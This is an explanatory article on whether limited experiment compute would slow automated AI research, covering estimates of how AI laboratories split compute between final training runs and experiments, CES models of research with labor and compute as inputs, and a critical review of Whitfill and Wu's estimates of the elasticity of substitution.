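# Compute for experiments as a limit on automated AI research

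## What do AI laboratories use compute for, and why might it run short?

Compute, in the AI industry's usage, is computing power: the arithmetic that specialized chips perform when developers train AI models, test them and run them. Automated AI research means that AI systems take over the work of human AI researchers, such as proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Part of this has already happened. At Anthropic, one of the leading developers, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

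A developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but most ideas for better AI also have to be tested on that limited supply of chips before anyone knows whether they work. How much this would slow research is an open question. It matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI-made improvements to software accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware.

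### The research cycle and its three uses of compute

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. She writes the code and launches a training run, usually with a second run that keeps the old order for comparison. Then she waits, studies the results and forms her next idea. If the new order helps, she will probably try it on a larger model, since a trick that works at small scale can fail at a large one. She may also vary the settings of the training procedure (its hyperparameters) or remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter (an ablation). Besides the chips and time needed for the runs, this research takes cognitive labor, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis, whether a person or an AI does it.

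AI laboratories use research compute in three ways. Training compute goes to the final run or runs that produce a released model. Experiment compute goes to research runs whose weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, do not end up in a released model. These include failed runs, ablations, and the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run. Research inference compute goes to running AI systems that do research work; inference means running a model after training. Laboratories also need chips to serve paying customers, which is not a research use.

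Research inference used little compute until recently. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower. Agents across its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June their total running time was below the human total. *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that this spending has recently doubled roughly every month. The same chips could be running experiments, so a laboratory has to divide them between the two uses.

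### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Much AI research aims to get more out of a given number of chips. Economists who study this research track algorithmic efficiency, *A*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *A* as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *A*.

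Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 units of compute this year to train a model of a certain quality. A year later, with better methods, it needs 250 units for the same quality, so A has risen fourfold. If the laboratory still owns 1,000 units, its effective compute is 4,000, meaning it can train a model that would have needed 4,000 units a year earlier. If it has also tripled its chips, its effective compute is 12,000. A software intelligence explosion would have to come entirely from increases in A, not from additional chips.

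Estimates of how fast A grows vary. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. It fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year. Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate, in which software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold increase each year. The GPT-2 measure covers one small model and one skill, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would include later capabilities and the dependence of some methods on scale. They consider the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories one of the biggest unknowns in the subject.

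### How much goes to experiments

The best-known figure on how OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024 comes from Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (October 2025). It draws on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. These gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch took that to mean two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between them, for a total of $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

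Epoch estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. The estimates add up to about $500 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. GPT-4.5 was a major part of the total. Epoch assumed that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the time, for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run on 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million.

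The other nine-tenths, loosely called "experiments", covers everything except the final runs of released models, including the generation of synthetic training data, basic research and the training of models that OpenAI never released. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. The guess about two years has little effect on the result, since at three years the R&D total would be $6 billion and the final runs about 8 percent of it. The estimate for GPT-4.5 has a larger effect. At the top of all three ranges at once, that run alone would have cost nearly $1.2 billion, almost a quarter of the total, though most of the spending would still have gone elsewhere.

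Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listing documents give R&D totals of $141 million for MiniMax over four quarters and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models that the company released over a period starting one quarter later. They estimated the cost of each final run by dividing its arithmetic operations by the speed the chip achieves in practice during training, then multiplying by a rental price. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it includes the company's Hailuo video models, whose training compute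 Denain and Wu had to guess within a tenfold range. Without those models it drops to 12.2 percent, which they call a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total.

Compute use can be measured directly when a developer opens its records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) does this for Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Of 8.34 million chip-hours, 6.85 million (82.2 percent) went to development. Development here includes hyperparameter searches, failed runs, ablations and tests of different data mixtures before the final runs, so it is close to experiment compute. The total excludes another 4.9 million hours that the project spent generating synthetic data on a different type of chip, so its scope is narrower than Epoch's.

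The Olmo 3 records also show that development's share of compute varied by training stage. It was 68.5 percent in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It was more than 90 percent in every later stage and 97.5 percent in the stage where the team tried out data mixtures. An earlier count by some of the same researchers, for models whose training was mostly pretraining, had put development at about half. The researchers attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each one brings its own settings and data choices. A pretraining-only project has one major development cycle, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

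*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a similar breakdown of compute for Moshi, a speech model, excluding the language model it builds on. Final training took less than 4 percent of the compute, and architecture design and hyperparameter tuning took 71 percent.

| Developer or model | Share of final runs | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Dollars; press reports and estimated run costs |
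| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | Dollars; listing documents and estimated run costs |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | Dollars; listing documents and estimated run costs |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | Chip-hours, without synthetic data generation |
| Moshi | under 4% | Compute, without the underlying language model |

Measuring compute in dollars or chip-hours somewhat overstates experiments relative to final runs. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more during research, because of debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Morrison and colleagues cite the same point as a reason to think the gap between development and final runs is larger in operations, but this looks like a slip, since the gap should be smaller. None of these sources reports research inference separately, which was probably small in the periods they cover but no longer is.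 Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how their R&D spending divides among people, data, experiments and inference.

### Chips, researchers and the size of an AI workforce

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI data that run to January 2026. More recently, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. This figure measures additions rather than total capacity, but if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

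A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The company has committed to about $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI, so they could take a larger share. But that share can grow only so far, and faster growth of the total would require capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to accelerate.

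This pace has been fast enough for laboratories staffed by humans. If a laboratory's research staff doubles or triples every year while its chip capacity grows 3.3-fold, compute per researcher rises by 10 to 65 percent a year. The staff growth rate is an assumption, because good public counts are hard to find. AI researchers would abruptly lower compute per researcher, because their number can jump without any hiring.

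Compute per researcher would fall sharply if a laboratory added many AI researchers without adding chips. In an example with invented round numbers, a laboratory has 100,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 researchers, or 100 chips each. If a million AI researchers shared those chips, each would have a tenth of one. Of Olmo 3's final jobs, the one that used the least compute was the last stages of training for the 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions, which took 4,169 chip-hours. A researcher could repeat it in less than two days with 100 chips, but would need nearly five years with a tenth of a chip. Researchers can pool their chips and run fewer experiments, but the total number of chip-hours stays the same.

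The AI workforce could be larger than a million. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate that once AI systems reach expert level, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher-day. Dividing the daily tokens by the tokens in a researcher-day gives 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way for the tokens in a researcher-day, which makes the range 2 million to 200 million. At 20 million, the laboratory in the illustration would have one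 chip for every 200 researchers.

This number depends on several assumptions. The main one, which Chan and colleagues state, is that an expert-level system will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If such a system needs a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, 20 million becomes 200,000, which is below their range but still far above the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. The calculation also gives all of OpenAI's inference capacity to research, leaving none for customers. And it treats a day of tokens on a benchmark as equal to a day of a top researcher's work, which no existing system justifies. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measure running time and give little indication of how much research gets done in that time.

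On one view, the supply of chips would limit the speed of automated AI research, because an idea is of little use until an experiment has tested it, and millions of AI researchers with no more chips than before would mostly be waiting for results. The limit would be tightest if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and if labor and compute are complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other.

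On the other view, researchers with abundant labor would find ways around the shortage, since they can already extrapolate from very small runs to large ones and more research could improve the extrapolation. Better software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and some algorithmic progress needs no experiments.

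## How do economists model research that needs both labor and compute?

The debate over whether compute will limit automated research is about how far labor can substitute for compute. Economists make this question precise by writing the pace of research as an equation with both as inputs. They usually start from Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, in which the stock of ideas grows faster when more people do research and, in most industries, more slowly once the easy ideas have been found. In the AI version, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, A.

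### The research equation

The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which A is rising. On the right, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor. The function F combines the two into a single quantity of research effort. (A constant for overall productivity also belongs on the right, but a suitable choice of units makes it 1.)

The parallelization exponent λ is at most 1. It is below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort gives only twice the progress.

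Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, A^(−β) · F^λ, which shows the effect of the diminishing-returns exponent β. With constant effort, the growth rate falls by about 24 percent each time A doubles if β is 0.4, stays constant if β is zero, and rises as A grows if β is negative.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) use this equation with small differences. The exponents are hard to estimate even in older industries. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the estimation methods and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

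For F, most authors choose a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The parameter ρ equals (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent.

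The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas function. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier paper that modeled research with compute and scientists as inputs, assumed σ = 1. It noted that if scientists are harder to replace than this assumption implies, the best investment plan might put more money into scientists.

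### The ceiling on progress

When compute and labor are complements (ρ < 0), a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. In units where a laboratory starts with K = 1 and L = 1, it also starts with F = 1. If it then adds labor but no chips, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, and F approaches γ^(1/ρ). With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so adding researchers alone could raise effort to at most 32 times its original level.

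The table gives research effort relative to the start, with compute fixed and γ = 0.5.

| ρ (σ) | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 (0.91) | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 (0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

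At ten times the labor, the table shows similar effort for values of ρ between 0 and −0.4, so a modest increase in labor would give little evidence of which value is right. Tom Davidson, who computed the same ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that values of ρ from −0.2 to 0 give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the results diverge sooner, since at 1,000 times the labor, effort is already three times higher with ρ = 0 than with ρ = −0.2.

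Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times today's. He doubts that these values apply to AI research. A maximum speed below 10 times today's seems implausible to him because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, a range based on his judgment about the maximum speed rather than on a measurement of ρ.

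The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. With ρ = −0.2, a γ of one-third gives a ceiling of 243, and a γ of two-thirds gives 7.6. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimizes its costs, the percentage by which effort rises when an input rises 1 percent equals that input's share of spending. So γ should be close to compute's share of the research budget at the starting point, but laboratories do not publish that share.

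The parallelization exponent, λ, also affects the ceiling. Davidson applies the CES formula directly to the pace of progress, but in the research equation the pace is F^λ, where F is research effort. If λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort becomes a ceiling of 5.7 on the pace.

### When AI researchers improve their own efficiency

So far labor has come from outside the model. In a software intelligence explosion it comes from the research itself, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu write this as

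L = H + A·K_inference / c

where H is human labor, K_inference is research inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher who can fully replace a human one. They hold human labor and all compute fixed. Once the AI researchers far outnumber the humans, L rises in proportion to A.

Let s be the percentage by which F rises when labor rises 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in A now raises labor by 1 percent and effort by s percent, so it changes the growth rate of A by λs − β percent. Progress accelerates as long as λs is greater than β. Whether acceleration can continue without limit depends on the value s approaches as labor becomes abundant, and σ determines that value.

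- If σ is above 1, labor eventually does nearly all the work and s approaches 1. The condition for an explosion is λ > β, the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, s is always 1−γ, so the condition is (1−γ)λ > β.
- If σ is below 1, effort approaches its ceiling and s falls to zero. The condition is β < 0.

The same returns to research can produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on σ. With the invented values λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, r is 1.5. In the long run, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15 percent if the inputs are substitutes, lowers it by about 7 percent if σ equals 1, and lowers it by about 24 percent if they are complements.

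Even if labor and compute are substitutes, it is uncertain whether r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that earlier estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability to values above 1. But the ranges also extend below 1, and the estimates rely on flawed measures of research input.

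Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for complements, β < 0, fairly implausible, though not impossible. It would mean that every improvement makes the next one proportionally easier to find, so a fixed team of humans with fixed compute could set off an explosion without any AI researchers. But Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has required more and more research effort. AI research has also used up some one-time gains. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

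Progress could still speed up considerably if the condition fails. Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and ρ = −0.2, and unlimited AI labor arrives all at once. Effort jumps 32-fold, which raises the growth rate of A eightfold (32^0.6). The growth rate then declines as ideas get harder to find, but it returns to its starting level only after A has risen about 180-fold. With ρ = −0.4, it returns after a 13-fold rise. So even when the shape of F rules out an explosion that goes on without limit, the parameter values determine how much progress happens before the speedup fades.

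Acceleration can also be temporary. With ρ = −0.2 and γ = 0.5, s starts at 0.5, then falls to 0.28 when labor has grown 100-fold and to 0.06 when it has grown a millionfold. Acceleration requires r to exceed 2 at the start, 3.5 at the 100-fold point and about 17 at the millionfold point. A laboratory could see its progress accelerate for a while and wrongly conclude that it would last.

All of these conditions assume that γ stays the same. Tadepalli derives a CES function by modeling research as many tasks, some of which AI can do and others only humans can. The tasks are complements, so human labor is the scarce input. A 1 percent rise in A increases AI researchers' output per chip by η percent and cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. An explosion then needs both λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β, and both can hold with a positive β.

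Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so his result does not show whether a shortage of it would stop an explosion. But the algebra applies to any scarce input. If better methods steadily reduced the part of research that needs experiments, γ would fall and the ceiling would rise. If γ fell fast enough, an explosion would be possible even with complements and diminishing returns.

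### Counting experiments instead of chips

The equation so far treats a chip-hour as equally useful whatever the size of the models a laboratory trains. Suppose instead that researchers learn about large models mainly from experiments of a similar size. Then each useful experiment costs more as training runs grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore offer a second form of the model, in which the number of near-frontier experiments, E, takes the place of K:

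E = x · K_research / K_training

K_research is experiment compute and K_training is training compute. Their ratio, K_research/K_training, is the number of full-size training runs the laboratory could do with its experiment compute. The factor x, which is at least 1, is how many times smaller than a full-size run an experiment can be and still be informative. If the two kinds of compute are equal and only full-size runs are informative, x is 1 and the laboratory can run one experiment. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 experiments.

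If a laboratory triples both its experiment compute and its training compute, E stays the same. Better algorithms do not raise E either, because they make both kinds of compute more effective by the same factor. In this form of the model, labor can grow enormously while E does not grow at all, even in years when the laboratory buys many chips.

Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x, however large, does not affect the conditions for an explosion. A rising x would affect them. If AI researchers became better at extrapolating from small runs, E would increase on a fixed stock of chips, and the ceiling would rise with it.

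Whitfill and Wu fit both forms to the same data from four AI companies. Their estimates show labor and compute as substitutes when K is total research compute, but as strong complements when E replaces K.

Davidson objects to the second form. He argues that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. One reply is that individual companies may have kept running as many of these experiments by spending more. A company whose training runs cost 100 times more than before could still use half of one run's compute for 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the run's size. Neither side offered data on how many such experiments companies ran.

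### Is CES the right function?

Economists use CES largely because it is convenient, with few parameters and good theoretical properties. Davidson knows of no strong empirical case for its exact form. He points out that in studies of ρ, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold. In a software intelligence explosion, the ratio of labor to compute would change by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the function over such a range.

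The function also describes only how today's inputs combine into today's output, with a fixed σ. Given time, people reorganize their work to suit the inputs they have. If a factory doubles its workers but not its equipment, the workers get in each other's way at first, and later the managers find a better layout. Davidson takes this explanation from a 2003 paper by Jones, in which inputs are complements in the short run but σ is 1 in the long run. He suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once. This assumes that reorganizing needs few experiments.

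Another difficulty is that L is a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than he does.

The most developed criticism is that CES treats labor and compute symmetrically. If extra labor soon stops helping when compute is fixed, extra compute must also soon stop helping when labor is fixed. A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, compared this implication with past growth in both inputs. The commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labor devoted to frontier research grew by three or four.

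If the inputs began in balance with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, and compute then grew 10^8-fold while labor grew 10^3.5-fold, another 1 percent of compute would now add less than 0.02 percent to research effort. A company minimizing its costs would then spend under 2 percent of its research budget on compute, but AI companies spend far more than that. Another commenter answered that compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies would be expected to use more of it per researcher. That is true, but if compute and labor are complements, compute's *share* of spending should still have fallen.

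Davidson accepted that the argument was strong against the version with raw compute and said it moved him further toward values of ρ above −0.2, but he thought it weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments. He guessed that E had fallen slightly over ten years, while labor, adjusted for duplicated work and lower average quality, had grown perhaps tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, a change of that size would make experiments scarcer without making extra labor useless. Companies would also have to keep buying more compute to hold E steady, which is consistent with their spending.

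The same commenter described an asymmetric alternative that could keep a low ceiling on the speedup from labor and still fit the record. In this model, more compute always speeds up research, while more labor multiplies the speed only up to a cap that hardly depends on the amount of compute. This is roughly F = K · m(L), where the multiplier m levels off as L grows. CES can be rearranged into a similar form, F = K · [γ + (1−γ)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ), but its multiplier depends on labor *per unit of compute*. A laboratory with ten times the compute needs ten times the labor to keep the same multiplier under CES, but no extra labor under the asymmetric model.

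A cap of this kind might exist because there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment, and because a laboratory with more chips can run larger experiments with the same staff. If there is such a cap, the enormous past growth of compute relative to labor is no longer evidence against a low ceiling. A software intelligence explosion still requires β < 0, because effort is still bounded when compute is fixed.

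In the asymmetric model, additional labor eventually becomes worthless if compute and labor grow at the same rate for long enough. The commenter thought this would be strange, but Davidson found it less so, because training runs grow along with compute, and researchers may learn nothing from an experiment a billionth the size of a training run. Neither expected additional labor to stop helping before research was ten times faster.

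The commenter's main argument against a low cap, in either model, was a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's compute whose researchers think ten times more slowly than humans, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter argued that if this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, as it might, then researchers who are better and faster than OpenAI's by a similar margin should give a gain of similar size, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits stopped at the current human level. Davidson answered that the slow company would not be short of compute, since its staff could not write experiments fast enough to use it, whereas human researchers now do ask for more. He still thought this was the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. He conceded that even slow researchers could use extra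 chips for automated searches, while the model implies that the chips would be useless to them.

A different criticism is that CES is a weakest-link model, in which one scarce input limits output. Davidson proposes modeling AI research as several routes to progress, such as extrapolating from small runs, designing better experiments, or building better software around existing models. Each route has its own ρ, and abundant AI labor would go to the one where compute matters least. Compute would then stop an explosion only if it limited every route. This may be too optimistic, because a route that needs little compute could also run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose compute cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. Progress speeds up at first, then stalls as the other part comes to account for nearly all of the cost.

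Cunningham and colleagues prefer to measure how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI rather than choose a function for F. They think F's shape depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people, both of which are poorly understood. The measurement doesn't require knowing F, and it can show whether progress is accelerating now. But forecasting progress in a laboratory with a thousand times the labor still requires an assumption about F, because the response would change as labor increased.

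## What have attempts to measure the trade-off found?

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies' own records, and apparently still the only one. They fitted both forms of the research equation to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got a σ of 2.58 with experiment compute as the input, which would make labor a good substitute for compute. But when they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10, which would make extra labor almost useless to a lab that cannot also run more experiments.

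### Four companies, 2014 to 2024

The method uses the link between σ and relative prices that follows from cost minimization:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Labor is human labor only, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems added nothing to it before 2025. The slope of the line is σ. Each observation is one company in one year, and each company has its own constant, so lasting differences in productivity between companies do not affect the slope.

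The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (Those spans add up to 25 company-years, two fewer than the 27 observations that Whitfill and Wu report.) The quality of the variables differs a lot:

- **Employees.** The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other staff. This does no harm if the research share of staff stayed constant. That seems unlikely for OpenAI, which was a nonprofit laboratory in 2016 and had a mass-market product by the end of 2022.
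- **Wages.** DeepMind's financial statements cover 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay.
- **Price of compute.** They took cloud rental prices per arithmetic operation, for the chips that each company was probably using that year.
- **Training compute.** They added up Epoch AI's estimates for each company's models in a given year. If a company released no major model, they repeated the previous year's figure.
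- **Experiment compute.** No company published this. The press had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at one-third of training compute for every company in every year.

The table gives their main estimates and the checks they ran, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | σ, experiment compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
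|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs cannot replace each other at all. The standard errors of the main estimates are probably too small because they are clustered by company, and four clusters are too few for that method to be reliable. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the underlying figures, the standard errors rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it.

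One of the checks differs from the main result, although Whitfill and Wu describe them all as qualitatively similar to it. With the different calculation of compute prices, the first form gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 (a ρ of about −0.12). An elasticity below 1 makes labor and compute complements, though 1 is well within the margin of error. So the finding that labor substitutes easily for compute depends on how one prices compute.

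The last row addresses the possibility that researchers became better at using compute, which could raise both their wages and their compute use without any substitution between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled work as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects what a company pays but presumably not how AI research works. The results barely changed, but in the second form the instrument is weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9 against a customary minimum of 10.

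### How the same history gives two answers

Both estimates come from the same spending decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's training compute and experiment compute each grow 1,000-fold while its staff grows tenfold, and that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Compute per employee has then risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. σ is the logarithm of the first change divided by the logarithm of the second, which is 2 in this example.

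Counting full-size experiments instead of compute gives a σ of 0.5, because a 100-fold rise in relative price produced a tenfold fall in use per employee. Each experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company can run as many of these experiments as before, but it has ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen tenfold.

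Compute's share of the budget has risen whether the input is taken to be compute or experiments. If it is compute, the company has spent a growing share on something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with a substitute. If it is experiments, the company has spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each form. The first has better data. But if it were the right one, adding training compute to the regression as a control should leave σ where it was, and σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This looks like strong evidence for the second form, but it is weaker than it looks because of the one-third assumption. The second regression is

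ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln K_training + constant

and since K is K_training divided by three, training compute is on both sides. It largely explains itself, which probably accounts for most of the regression's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98). Moving it all to one side leaves only headcount on the other. The coefficient that Whitfill and Wu report as σ therefore measures how headcount moved with relative wages when training compute stayed the same. Any error in the training compute figures also enters both sides, which pushes this coefficient down toward zero or below, even if the first form is true. Those figures probably contain large errors.

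The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value in every company and year, so the regression cannot show how companies behave when they can run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu call this variable their coarsest, and concede in a footnote that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. That would make experiment compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it, a 27-fold difference. Both numbers seem to come from the same documents that OpenAI showed investors. Whitfill and Wu used OpenAI's own division between research and training compute, which Epoch AI did not accept.

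This conflict affects the two values of σ only if the ratio drifted over time, because an error of the same factor in every year is absorbed into the constant. In the example above, a ninefold rise in experiment compute relative to training compute would move the values from 2 and 0.5 to about 3 and 0. A ninefold fall would put both close to 1. Outsiders don't know which way the ratio moved at these four companies. The Olmo 3 records suggest that it rises as training gains more stages, but they cover only one developer, a nonprofit.

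The regressions also assume that companies could buy as much labor and compute as they wanted at the listed prices. AI companies have grown so fast that the difficulty of hiring and training people may have limited them more than wages did. Some compute came with investment deals, and some was probably bought ahead of need. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive". They see the main open question as whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute, which is where the two forms differ.

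Ho and Whitfill assumed that σ is 1, which makes compute's weight γ equal to its share of research spending. They estimated that share at 59 to 75 percent for OpenAI. With a central value of two-thirds, only a third of the returns to research effort is left to sustain an explosion, and all their estimates fall below the threshold for one.

### Borrowing from manufacturing

Epoch AI said there was no good estimate of σ for AI research, but argued that complementarity is common elsewhere and should inform expectations. It cited a 2014 study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimated that σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI wrote that a σ of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

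Davidson quotes this passage in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* but was not sure where the tenfold figure came from. One way to get it is from the research equation. With γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, research effort can rise to at most about five times its starting level. The growth rate then returns to its starting value once A has risen by a factor of 5^r, where r is the returns to research effort. That factor is less than ten as long as r is below about 1.4.

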